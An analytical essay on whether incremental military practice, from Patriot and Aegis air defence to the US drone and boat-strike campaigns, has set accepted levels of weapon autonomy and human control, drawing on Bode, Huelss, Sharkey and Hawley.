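# How incremental deployments set the accepted level of AI autonomy

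## How a practice can become a standard

Some political scientists argue that governments and companies tend to write rules on how much an AI system may do without a human decision only after armies, firms and private users have let their systems act alone in one respect after another. In their view, the arrangement has come to look normal by then, and whoever drafts the rule starts from it. For example, some ship-mounted guns of the late 1970s could already track and target incoming missiles automatically. Crews had stood watch over such guns for more than thirty years by the time states held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention in 2014.

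The theory comes from International Relations, the academic study of dealings between states. Bode and Huelss (2018) developed it for weapons in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*. It claims both that practices come before rules and that they help shape them. People easily confuse these two claims, but a practice may be older than a rule without having influenced it.

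### Norms, practices and autonomy

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) reports general agreement that a norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as doctors or states. It need not be written down. A practice is a patterned way of doing things (Bode and Huelss, 2022, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*), such as how a crew confirms a target before firing. A single improvised act is not a practice, because a practice must be repeated and shared by a group.

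Autonomy here means the degree to which a system acts without a person directing or approving the action. It depends on how the system is deployed as well as on its hardware, so the same machine can have different levels of autonomy under different settings. South Korea developed a stationary sentry robot, the SGR-A1, for its border with North Korea, with heat and motion sensors and an automatic firing system. In theory, it could detect, select and shoot a person without human intervention, though Bode and Huelss note that it remains unclear how easily its operators could switch it to work that way. They add that many existing weapons arguably need only a software update to reach a higher level of autonomy. The level can therefore rise without anyone building or announcing a new weapon, which is a large part of why a gradual change is hard to see from outside.

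### From step approval to no human role

Writers on weapons usually describe the human role with the image of a loop. A person is in the loop when the system waits for a decision, on the loop when the system acts and the person can override it, and out of the loop when nobody has a part in the individual decision. The image is crude. ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity* points out that "in the loop" could mean pressing a button to start an attack, or merely programming a weapon for its mission. Noel Sharkey, a specialist in robotics and AI at the University of Sheffield, drew up a finer scale, which he set out in his chapter *Staying in the loop* (2016). It has five levels of human supervisory control:

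1. A person deliberates about a specific target and then starts any attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a short time in which to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks it with no person involved.

Up to level 3, no attack happens until a person approves it, which is called step approval. At level 4, the attack goes ahead unless a person vetoes it, so the person's job becomes supervision. At level 5, people build and deploy the system but have no role at the moment of action. These levels fit civilian software just as well. An agent, meaning an AI system with tools that let it run code or buy things, may ask for approval before each action, but many agents also have an auto-approve setting that lets them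 act without asking.

A deployment can lose human control without changing its nominal level of autonomy. *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) warns about ranked target lists in particular, because people tend to accept what a computer proposes, a tendency called automation bias. An operator without time to deliberate may take the top entry, in which case the deployment is still nominally at level 2 but the program has in effect chosen the target. The phrase "meaningful human control", common in the weapons debate, distinguishes a person who can understand, decide and stop from one who is merely present.

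Rule-makers could use Sharkey's levels too. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose "if-then" rules, in which the mission, the place and the task determine which of five levels, slightly modified from Sharkey's, the law would require for each use of a weapon. Someone would then choose the level openly and in advance, whereas on the theory that Bode and Huelss defend, it is mostly settled through practice.

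### The older account: persuasion

In the 1990s, scholars of norms tended to trace a standard's origin to a campaign. Finnemore and Sikkink described a norm's life cycle in three stages, starting with norm entrepreneurs, people with strong ideas about how states ought to behave who work through an organisation to persuade governments. Henry Dunant, for example, was a Genevan banker who helped found what became the Red Cross after being shaken by the battle of Solferino in 1859. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war.

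If the campaign wins over a critical mass of states, usually at least a third, a cascade follows in which other governments adopt the norm without much pressure at home. They do so because they want to belong among respectable states and because their leaders want to think well of themselves. Women's suffrage spread this way. Twenty states had granted it by 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. The ban on anti-personnel land mines spread much faster. About sixty states supported it in May 1997, and roughly twice as many had joined the Ottawa treaty by December. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Finnemore and Sikkink note that many norms never get that far.

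In this account, a norm starts with somebody who wants it. Finnemore and Sikkink did allow for another route. They wrote that repeated behaviour and habit may help to entrench a norm after a cascade, and that changes of procedure can lead to "gradual and inadvertent" convergence in what people think right. But they gave this only one paragraph in a long article, and most later research studied norms that somebody had set out to promote.

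### Two criticisms and a mechanism

Bode and Huelss criticise this literature for looking for norms only in open deliberation among governments and campaigners, when norms also arise in practice. States stigmatised chemical and nuclear weapons after armies had used them. Scholars studied the debates that followed but paid much less attention to how certain ways of using the weapons had come to seem acceptable.

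Bode and Huelss also criticise research for concentrating on fundamental norms, which are general standards of what is right or lawful, such as human rights. They want to add procedural norms, which are standards of what is suitable or efficient inside an organisation. An earlier typology by the political scientist Antje Wiener already included standardised procedures, but at the bottom of a hierarchy, as the means of carrying out fundamental norms. Bode and Huelss think procedural norms can also influence fundamental ones.

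A practice can become a standard in two ways. First, a procedural norm may determine what a fundamental norm requires. If a government promises that humans will keep control over the use of force, how much control they have depends on how many seconds the operator has, what the screen shows and whether her training rewards hesitation. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, finds that several international initiatives endorse human control or oversight, but none makes clear what quality of control is enough, so established patterns of use set that threshold. Second, a procedural norm may displace the fundamental one, when people come to treat the efficient way of doing something as the right way.

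The process begins with the operational advantages of autonomy. A remote-controlled weapon has to send sensor data to a person and wait for an order, which takes time, and an enemy can interfere with the link. A machine can also process more data than an operator can absorb. Bode and Huelss (2017) quote a US Marine Corps lawyer who thought that human decision-making might prove counterproductive in a war against a near-equal opponent. Some scholars also expect machines to be cheaper than soldiers in the long run. The US Department of Veterans Affairs spent an estimated $213 billion on medical and disability payments connected with the "War on Terror" between 2001 and 2016.

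The advantage becomes a routine through design, testing and training. Engineers build for a reaction time, testers measure it, and instructors teach crews to work at that speed. After enough repetition, the crew follows the routine because it is how a competent crew does the job, rather than because somebody has calculated its benefit. The routine is then a procedural norm. Each change along the way is small and looks technical, so few outsiders argue about it. Bode and Huelss suspect that procedural norms may be powerful precisely because they attract so little ethical dispute.

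Governments and the public must then come to accept the standard too, which is harder than establishing it within an organisation. Bode and Huelss describe this as a "logic of consequences" spilling into a "logic of appropriateness". People who did something because it worked start to do it, and defend it, because they consider it proper. This shift is easiest when a practice already seems both effective and right. Protecting its own soldiers' lives is efficient for an army, for example, and most of the public will also think it right. Once one state has made the shift, others feel pressure to follow so they don't fall behind, and the earlier standard becomes difficult to restore.

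The 2018 article also offers the least evidence for the move into public judgement. Bode and Huelss write largely about what "could" happen, and they present the article as the outline of a research programme. They also acknowledge procedural norms that work against autonomy. Armies are built around control and dislike giving it up, and the US military cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after spending heavily on them. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a computer warning of incoming nuclear missiles to be a false alarm and did not report it. An organisation that learned from his case would train people to doubt the machine. Routine can therefore limit autonomy as well as increase it. The expectation that it will mostly increase autonomy is a forecast about which procedural norms will prevail, and one could doubt that forecast while accepting that practices can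 become standards.

*Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices* (Bode, 2023) refines the theory by distinguishing deliberative practices, such as a government publicly justifying a strike, from non-deliberative ones, such as how a crew operates a weapon out of public view. Either kind can produce norms, but not every practice does. Much depends on how many actors perform the practice and who they are.

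### Why this is not customary law

International lawyers have long accepted that conduct can make law. The Statute of the International Court of Justice lists custom among the sources the court applies and describes it as "evidence of a general practice accepted as law". States must follow the practice widely and consistently enough for it to be general, and they must do so in the belief that the law requires or allows it, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. A practice that states follow only out of courtesy does not become law, even if it is old and every state observes it.

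The practices that Bode and Huelss study usually meet neither requirement for customary international law. Only a few states have the most advanced systems, so the conduct is not general. An operator's way of checking a screen also doesn't express a belief about international law, and outsiders may never learn of it. In Bode and Huelss's view, even drone strikes, which governments have defended in legal language, fall short, yet such practices create a status quo that is hard to challenge. Bode therefore distinguishes an international legal order, made up of treaties, established custom and other formal standards, from a wider normative order that also includes unwritten understandings of what is appropriate. A practice can enter the normative order without meeting the requirements for customary law.

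This lets the theory cover more cases but also makes it harder to check. Unlike custom, which has a demanding standard of proof, an unwritten understanding has no agreed standard, so a scholar who wants to find one in a set of operating routines may find it too easily.

### Habit or rule?

The main conceptual objection is older than the debate about weapons. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished between a social habit and a social rule. If the members of a group go to the cinema every Saturday night, nobody reproaches one who stays at home. But where men must bare their heads in church, a man who keeps his hat on has done something wrong, and others criticise him and regard his conduct as a good reason for doing so. The two regularities may look alike from outside, but a rule also needs people who treat it as a standard for themselves and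 each other.

Finnemore and Sikkink similarly write that we recognise the breaking of a norm because it brings disapproval or stigma. They also insist on identifying a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, for instance through the excuses people make. Inferring the norm from the behaviour and then using it to explain that behaviour would be circular. When the United States explained at length why it needed land mines in Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm against them.

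One objection to Bode and Huelss is that a practice can be widespread without being a standard. Operators in many countries may approve targets in seconds, for decades, out of a habit they themselves regret. Bode holds that norms are normative and also make things normal. On that definition, a widespread practice is already well on the way to being a norm, which leaves out the interesting question of how a common practice becomes a standard.

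Practice theorists can reasonably reply that a practice already carries standards, because they define it as a competent performance. If an operator stops to question every correct alert, her commander will criticise her. This meets Hart's requirement that others treat a departure as a fault, which need not be a moral one. The absence of criticism also does little to show that no norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink themselves say that a deeply internalised norm may provoke no reaction, because everyone conforms and takes it for granted.

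This seems right, but it establishes only the procedural norm. A crew can regard slowness as incompetent without anyone outside regarding speed as acceptable. *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics* (Bernstein, Glas and Laurence, 2025) distinguishes standards of competence from shared beliefs about what is appropriate. The two may match closely, or they may diverge without anyone intending it. United Nations peacekeepers have joined host governments in military operations against insurgents, while the organisation has continued to call its work impartial. States have largely stopped declaring war since 1945, though the formal rules requiring them to do so have not changed.

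In cases like these, practice has changed but the stated norm has not. Bernstein and colleagues hypothesize that the two tend to converge over the long term. This could happen in either direction. The norm might loosen to fit the practice, or the gap might become embarrassing enough that people bring the practice back into line. Bode and Huelss have described the first outcome well, but finding out whether it is the usual one would require examining cases.

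### Four tests

Four questions help to decide whether practice set the accepted level of autonomy in a given case.

The easiest question to answer is whether the practice came before the rule. It does not always. Bode and Huelss contrast submarines, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons, which states regulated after using them in war, with blinding lasers, which states banned before the weapons became fully operational. If the rule came first and people obeyed it, the claim that practice set the standard fails for that case.

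A case fits the theory better if autonomy grew in small steps, with little public decision-making. A product update that moves one more action from "ask" to "proceed" is much closer to what the theory describes than a sudden, well-publicized jump announced by a minister or chief executive. Such a jump is a different process, even if no law existed beforehand.

A level of autonomy has gained *acceptance* when people treat it as proper, not merely when it is common. This turns Hart's point into an empirical test. Signs of acceptance would include people defending the level as right, people criticising those who demand more human involvement, and surveys or experiments showing that approval rises with familiarity. Heavy use alone is not a sign of acceptance, since people put up with many things they dislike. It also matters whose acceptance is measured, because operators, governments and the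 people affected may judge the level quite differently.

The test for *carry-over* is whether later rules or debates started from the existing level of autonomy. Diplomats might treat systems already in service as the baseline for what is acceptable, or a court might interpret a law requiring "reasonable" conduct by looking at what the industry does. *Meaningful Human Control* (Roff and Moyes, 2021) raises an open question for negotiators about how far current practice should shape future expectations, given that human control over existing weapons already has limits. Because the question is about what should happen, a negotiator can know what armies do and still decline to make it the standard.

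The sequence and small-steps tests concern timing, while the acceptance and carry-over tests concern cause. A case that passes only the first two shows that the practice came before the standard but doesn't show that the practice caused it.

Even a case that passes all four may have another explanation. One possibility is that people let machines do more only because the machines have become more reliable. They would then have reached the same level of autonomy by any route, and the routine would reflect the improvement without influencing that level. If this is right, similar technology should settle at similar levels of autonomy wherever people use it. If two organisations run much the same system and one keeps step approval while the other drops it, something besides the technology is affecting how much autonomy they allow.

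The other rival explanation is open choice, in which someone with authority decided on the level of autonomy for reasons they could state, and practice followed. Drones are a disputed case. Bode cites the view that politics rather than technology drove the rise of targeted killing, and replies that the two are too closely intertwined to analyse in isolation. That may be true, but a theory that incorporates rival explanations in this way becomes difficult to test. It is better to look for a dated order or published policy that set the level before the practice had spread. Where one exists, open choice is the simpler explanation, and proponents of the theory of practice have to show what it adds.

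## Air defence systems and the shrinking role of the operator

Air defence offers the longest record for testing the theory. At least 89 militaries operate systems that track and shoot down aircraft or missiles, and armed forces have had decades to show whether they accept these weapons firing without human approval.

### From radar contact to launch

An air defence system has radars, a command module, launchers and interceptors, which are usually missiles. The radar picks up an object and measures its course and speed. Software in the command module compares these with stored threat profiles and with the flight paths of known aircraft. Many systems also run an identification friend or foe (IFF) check, sending the object a coded radio query that equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. If the object still looks hostile, the software ranks it against any other threats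 and calculates where an interceptor could hit it.

The operator's next task depends on the mode. In manual mode, which Patriot's makers call semi-automatic, the operator must approve every launch. In automatic mode, the operator only supervises while the system fires at whatever meets its criteria. Someone still has to switch automatic mode on, and the rules of engagement (a military's orders about when its forces may shoot) can forbid its use.

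Three American systems come up most often in the debate. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship or base at close range. Patriot is a land-based missile system with a much longer range, and two people work in its control station. Aegis connects a warship's radars, computers and weapons, and can track more than a hundred targets at once. Each can detect a target and fire on it with very little human input.

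In automatic mode, air defence systems can leave an operator only seconds to veto an attack. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) lists reported times between detecting a target and firing at it. Several short-range systems take around six seconds, and Russia's longer-range S-400 takes nine or ten. In that time, an operator who wants to intervene has to notice the target, find a reason to doubt the software's classification and act on the doubt.

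### Why crews became supervisors

The original reason for reducing the operator's role was speed. In the 1970s, navies concluded that their defences reacted too slowly to low-flying anti-ship missiles, and they introduced automatic close-range weapons such as Phalanx. Hesitation could be fatal, as it was in May 1987, when an Iraqi jet fired two missiles into the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The crew had watched the jet for an hour, and the captain had decided not to engage it.

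The history of Patriot shows this change within a single system. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls that Patriot in semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than its predecessor, but that automatic mode was a large jump. A contractor's engineer told him that the automatic mode's control logic came from Safeguard, an early 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot had to work lower, in more crowded airspace, where software was far more likely to mistake one object for another. Early studies, including Hawley's, suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary air threats. When the Army first fielded Patriot in January 1984, its guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode.

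The 1991 Gulf War reversed this. The Army had upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step, and crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. The official success rate against Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia was 79 per cent, but a congressional inquiry put the overall rate below 9 per cent. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes how a software timing error kept a Patriot from intercepting a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. There were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

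The Army nevertheless came home confident. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on automatic mode, but it had no effect. Over the following decade, the Army shortened training and staffed the consoles with less experienced crews. It seems to have assumed that a more automatic weapon needs less skilled operators, which Hawley considers one of the most common myths about automation.

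### Twenty-eight systems

To find out how far this pattern extended beyond Patriot, Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems, which at least sixty states have operated. Eleven are close-range weapons, eleven defend a wider area and six were built against ballistic missiles. They chose systems from the leading developers of autonomous weapons and covered the period from the 1970s onwards. They deliberately included some that campaigners thought harmless, such as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, and some that had shot down airliners. Each entry gives the system's history, upgrades and automated functions. Where they could find the data, they added the system's response time and the number of targets it can track and engage at once, as rough indicators of how much a person can still do.

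The upgrades mostly handed tasks to the software bit by bit. Bode and Watts conclude from the catalogue, and from a close study of accidents involving four systems, that operators now hold "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator in automatic mode has almost nothing to do while the system works. When it goes wrong, she has to realise this within seconds, so she needs to know how the software classifies targets, what its weaknesses are and what else is in the sky. Long, quiet watches prepare her poorly for this. An American general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

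The catalogue is better evidence of what the systems can do than of how their crews use them. Its sources are manufacturers' brochures, ministry fact sheets, think-tank reports, databases and the press. Sellers may exaggerate automation, and some use "autonomous" to mean only that a unit can operate when cut off from its headquarters. Bode and Watts acknowledge that they could not see the rules of engagement, so a system may have an automatic mode that its crews seldom use. Their conclusion about operators therefore depends heavily on the accidents, which are cases where human control failed. Nobody has assembled a comparable record of the times an operator correctly overruled the software.

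### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado began its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A US Patriot battery nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the screen showed it coming straight at the battery.

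The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, explains how this happened. The classification criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, rather than on those Iraq was known to have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The lack of an IFF reply counted as a further sign of hostility. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that its aircrew did not know about. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider air picture.

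The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They fired under their rules for self-defence and killed both men on board. The officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

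A person approved this launch. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the contributory factors, but the term refers to the battery working without its normal links to headquarters. The failure was in step approval itself. A crew that agreed promptly with the computer was doing its job as the Army had defined it, which is close to what Bode and Huelss mean by a procedural norm.

Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready", which was supposed to give people a chance to check the target again. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion level ordered launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries below him were in automatic mode, the order amounted, by Hawley's account, to a command to fire,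 and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found a US Navy F-18, and the pilot died.

These two shootdowns were among Patriot's eleven engagements in the war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, and none caused damage. But the board also found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air defence systems shared too little data. It criticised Patriot's "largely automatic" operating protocol, which would suit a heavy missile attack, whereas in Iraq there were nine missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties. With about sixty Patriot units in the field, radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so somebody was likely to be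 killed even if the error rate was tiny. The board recommended giving operators more control.

### Two airliners

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis had supplied accurate data showing that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them like an attacking fighter. Automation added to the confusion because the system had changed the airliner's track number by itself and reused the old number for an American aircraft elsewhere, apparently without the captain's knowledge. But people identified the target and chose to fire, about four minutes after it appeared, under rules of engagement that the Navy had loosened after the attack on the Stark. The captain of a nearby frigate without Aegis had the same radar data and held his fire because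 the aircraft had not behaved like a fighter.

Ding blames the way the Navy bought the system. An engineer at the contractor, RCA, had served on warships in Vietnam and wanted the display to show whether a target's altitude was rising or falling. His managers refused, partly because the screen was short of space and partly because the Navy had not asked for it. Operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper, in the middle of a battle. On this account, the main fault was that the designers heard too little from users, which could also have happened with a less autonomous weapon. Bode would also count design among the practices that determine human control. In an interview for the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, she points out that design choices determine whether a person can question a system's output, and that people can change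 only so much once the system is in use. But Ding's remedy is to consult operators earlier, which might prevent accidents without changing the level of autonomy.

Automation's role in the downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 is harder to establish. An Iranian crew shot down the airliner near Tehran with a Russian-made Tor-M1 missile system on 8 January 2020, killing 176 people, hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops. According to an Iranian commander, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors for authorisation and had about ten seconds to decide. Bode and Watts could not tell from the evidence public in February 2021 which mode the system was in. They thought manual mode more likely, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software should not have confused the two. If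 so, the short reaction time and the state of alert mattered more than any automated decision.

### An unspoken norm

Bode and Watts infer from this record that armed forces have tacitly accepted a reduced role for the operator. Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, argues that militaries had already produced a standard of human control through the way they designed air defence systems, trained crews and operated the systems. Under that standard, a person with little time and little understanding of the target is an adequate decision-maker. Diplomats at the Geneva talks treat autonomous weapons as a future problem, to be prevented by writing down a standard of meaningful human control. Nobody announced the existing standard, and diplomats have mostly ignored it or endorsed it without examining what operators do.

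In 2017 the UN's disarmament research institute observed that the international discussion of autonomous weapons had not been about air defence systems like these, which were already long in service. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, wrote in a 2020 FAQ that Phalanx and Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control", because they work in controlled settings, target munitions and let a person override them.

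This evidence makes it plausible that operators have little real control and that few people in Geneva have objected, but it is much less useful for explaining why. Diplomats may have set older weapons aside because no navy would give up its last defence against missiles, or because they see no moral problem in shooting down a missile. They would be silent in either case, so their silence doesn't show which explanation is right. The norm is also unspoken, so no official can be quoted stating it.

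Officials' public statements tend to favour human control. In 2014 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that a human assesses every target and authorises every release of weapons in UK operations. He described Phalanx as an exception only in how it acquires targets, and insisted that a person must still authorise it to fire. That is hard to reconcile with its automatic mode, unless British crews never use that mode or switching it on counts as authorisation. Either way, the minister evidently thought that Parliament expected a human decision. Finnemore and Sikkink look for norms in the justifications people offer, and by that method his answer is evidence for the older standard.

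### Objections

Defenders of these systems call them a special case because they mostly protect ships and bases, and shoot at missiles and aircraft rather than at people on the ground. Bode and Watts reply that such limits did not save the crews and passengers described above, and that the Tornado's crew died in an engagement that the rules classed as self-defence. This is a good answer to the claim that air defence is harmless, but it doesn't establish that acceptance spreads. Nothing in the catalogue rules out that a government could accept Phalanx firing at a missile and still refuse to let a machine select a soldier as a target.

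Some attacks come too fast for any human to react in time. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks a high level of automation is necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, and warns that operators who trust the machine too little could be overwhelmed. This justifies having an automatic mode, but not using it routinely. The Tornado's crew would probably have lived if the battery had delayed. Better technology did not determine the level of autonomy either, because the Army relied on automatic mode despite known classification errors. Patriot crews worked under guidance against automatic mode in 1984, relied on it from 1991 and lost the authority to fire on their own in 2003. The missiles, software and threat changed in that time, but the level of autonomy went down as well as up, and somebody in command had a choice each time.

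The restrictions placed on Patriot crews in 2003 are also the best evidence that militaries correct themselves. After a Patriot shot down an F-18, the Air Force barred the units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017. The Army also began teaching crews to question the software's classifications. The US Navy had already paid for seven years of research and redesigned parts of the Aegis display after the Iran Air disaster.

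Bode and Watts regard such measures as tactical, since no military went on to ask whether it should keep adding automation. Hawley partly supports them. In 2017 he found that training was still too short and crews still rotated out before they became proficient, and tests of new software continued to produce incidents like those of 2003. But Bode and Watts give too little weight to the Air Force's order. It restored step approval despite a real military disadvantage and lasted for at least fourteen years, which would be unexpected of an organisation that has come to see a token human role as appropriate.

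### The four tests

Practice came decades before any international rule. The US Army did start with a written standard, the 1984 guidance, but wartime practice displaced it. That helps the theory more than a complete absence of rules would, because the change can be measured against the guidance.

Small steps are easy to find across the catalogue, but less so in Patriot. By Hawley's account, its automatic mode was a leap. The Army took it during a war to meet an obvious threat, but used a switch that was already on the console, so outsiders had no new weapon to debate.

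The evidence on acceptance is mixed. Between 1991 and 2003, trusting the machine was part of being a competent Patriot operator, and the Army dismissed an expert's objections. There is much less evidence of approval outside the crews. The Defense Science Board wanted more human control. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile that hit the F-18. Hawley thinks this was unfair, but the board evidently still believed that overruling the machine was the director's job.

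Carry-over is clearest in how the military interprets its existing obligations. Bode and Watts cite a 1987 US law that requires an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences use lethal force. Nobody has defined the phrase. In Hawley's experience, developers and commanders consider the requirement for human control met even if it means little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

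## Armed drones and targeted killing

A pilot and a sensor operator control an armed drone from a ground station, often thousands of miles away, and fire its missiles at a target that other people have usually approved. Bode and Huelss describe drones as remote-controlled and contrast them with autonomous weapons. The American drone campaign is therefore not a case of machines gaining autonomy. Writers on autonomous weapons cite it because it is a well-documented example of a government condemning a way of killing and later treating it as routine.

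Banka and Quinn's *Killing Norms Softly* (2018) defines targeted killing as the deliberate killing of an identified person whom officials have chosen in advance, without any independent judicial process. Lawyers and officials still disagree about whether this amounts to assassination, but the US government mostly treated it as assassination for a quarter of a century.

### The ban before 2001

In 1975 the Senate's Church Committee documented CIA involvement in plots against foreign leaders such as Fidel Castro. President Gerald Ford responded in February 1976 with an executive order that banned assassination but did not define it. The committee had wanted a statute, which would have been harder for a later president to reinterpret.

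In 1984 an official on President Reagan's National Security Council proposed hiring Lebanese teams to kill militants who had bombed American facilities. The CIA's leaders thought this would violate the ban. Reagan approved the plan anyway, and dropped it only after a prospective contractor set off an unauthorised car bomb that killed eighty people. In 1985 officials formally discussed, for the first time, interpreting the ban to exclude terrorists. After al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in Africa in 1998, President Clinton authorised the CIA to capture Osama bin Laden and to kill him if he resisted. CIA officers later testified that they had understood they could kill him only during a credible attempt to capture him. One senior officer said he would have refused a direct order to kill bin Laden.

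American diplomats applied the same standard to an ally. In July 2001, Secretary of State Colin Powell expressed "distress and opposition" over Israel's targeted killings of Palestinian militants. The US ambassador to Israel called them extrajudicial killings and said his government did not support them.

### From one strike to hundreds

The United States first used the Predator, then an unarmed surveillance drone, in the Balkans in 1995. Late in Clinton's presidency, a CIA drone spotted bin Laden in Afghanistan, but the Pentagon needed five hours to prepare a missile strike and he got away. Arming the drone itself would shorten that delay, and the Air Force test-fired a missile from a Predator in early 2001. The CIA did not want to operate armed drones, and a week before the attacks of 11 September its director, George Tenet, reportedly said it would be "a terrible mistake" for the agency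 to do so.

Four days after the September 11 attacks, CIA director George Tenet presented President Bush with a plan to hunt and kill al-Qaeda's members anywhere in the world, and briefed his colleagues on armed drones. Bush secretly gave the CIA that authority. The first armed drone mission took place over Afghanistan on 7 October 2001. On 3 November 2002, a drone strike in Yemen killed an al-Qaeda commander, Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, and five others. It was the first such strike outside a conventional battlefield, and officials approved it under delegated powers without asking the president.

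Strikes remained rare for several years. The second came in Pakistan in the summer of 2004. By one count, the Bush administration carried out nine strikes outside conventional combat before its final year and 36 in that year. President Obama authorised more strikes in his first year than Bush had in eight, and 128 in 2010. Over Obama's two terms, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 563 strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen. The New America Foundation, a think tank, estimated that 353 strikes in Pakistan killed between 1,934 and 3,094 people, including 129 to 162 civilians.

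Many of those people were not on any list of names. In a signature strike, officials approve an attack on unidentified people because their behaviour resembles that of militants. Press accounts date the start of these strikes in Pakistan to 2008, when the numbers jumped. This was a large extension of the original idea. Bush had reportedly asked for a scorecard of al-Qaeda leaders to cross off, and officials defended the programme by citing the danger that particular individuals posed. The evidence for a signature strike is a pattern of behaviour, such as armed men gathering at a suspected training camp, which an observer can easily misread. Since the government rarely confirmed its targets, outside researchers could not reliably separate signature strikes from strikes on known individuals, and their counts include both.

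### The rules catch up

The programme had internal rules from early on, but these were so secret that officials carried them by hand between offices. Before the 2012 election, the White House hurried to write a fuller set, partly so that a new president would inherit clear standards if Obama lost. These became the Presidential Policy Guidance of May 2013. The administration published a summary at the time and a redacted text in 2016, after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued for it.

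The guidance kept most of what the CIA and the military were already doing. Officials had built a database of possible targets, and more than a hundred of them took part in vetting names. The guidance turned this routine into a formal procedure of nomination, legal review and approval. It also kept the premise that the United States was at war with al-Qaeda and could kill its members far from any battlefield without going to a court. It required a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, but relied on a broad meaning of "imminent" that the administration had already adopted. According to an earlier Justice Department memo, the government did not need clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future.

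Other parts of the guidance were stricter. Officials had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt, and had to conclude that capture was not feasible. These conditions did not apply in "areas of active hostilities" such as Afghanistan, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2015 that Obama had secretly excused the CIA from the imminent-threat requirement in Pakistan. In January 2015, a strike on an al-Qaeda compound in Pakistan killed two hostages, an American and an Italian, whose presence was unknown to the CIA. The guidance is also unlikely to have caused the fall in strikes, because the Bureau's count for Pakistan had already dropped from 128 in 2010 to 50 in 2012, the year before the guidance.

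Later presidents alternately loosened and tightened these conditions. In 2017 the first Trump administration dropped the imminent-threat requirement and let commanders approve more strikes without the White House. President Biden required White House approval again in 2021, and in 2022 he signed a policy that restored much of the 2013 system. The second Trump administration relaxed the limits within weeks of taking office in 2025. None of these presidents gave up targeted killing, and the argument inside the government had moved from whether to do it to who should approve strikes and how certain they should be.

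### Drug boats and a head of state

In September 2025, the US military began attacking boats that it accused of carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the eastern Pacific. The strikes had killed 205 people by the end of May 2026, according to NPR's *U.S. strike on alleged drug boat kills 3 in Pacific Ocean* (2026). They stopped for more than two months that summer and resumed in August, when PBS NewsHour's *U.S. strikes a vessel in the eastern Pacific, killing 2 people* (2026) put the total at 223 dead in 67 strikes. By 28 October, more than 70 strikes had killed at least 240 people, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people* (2026).

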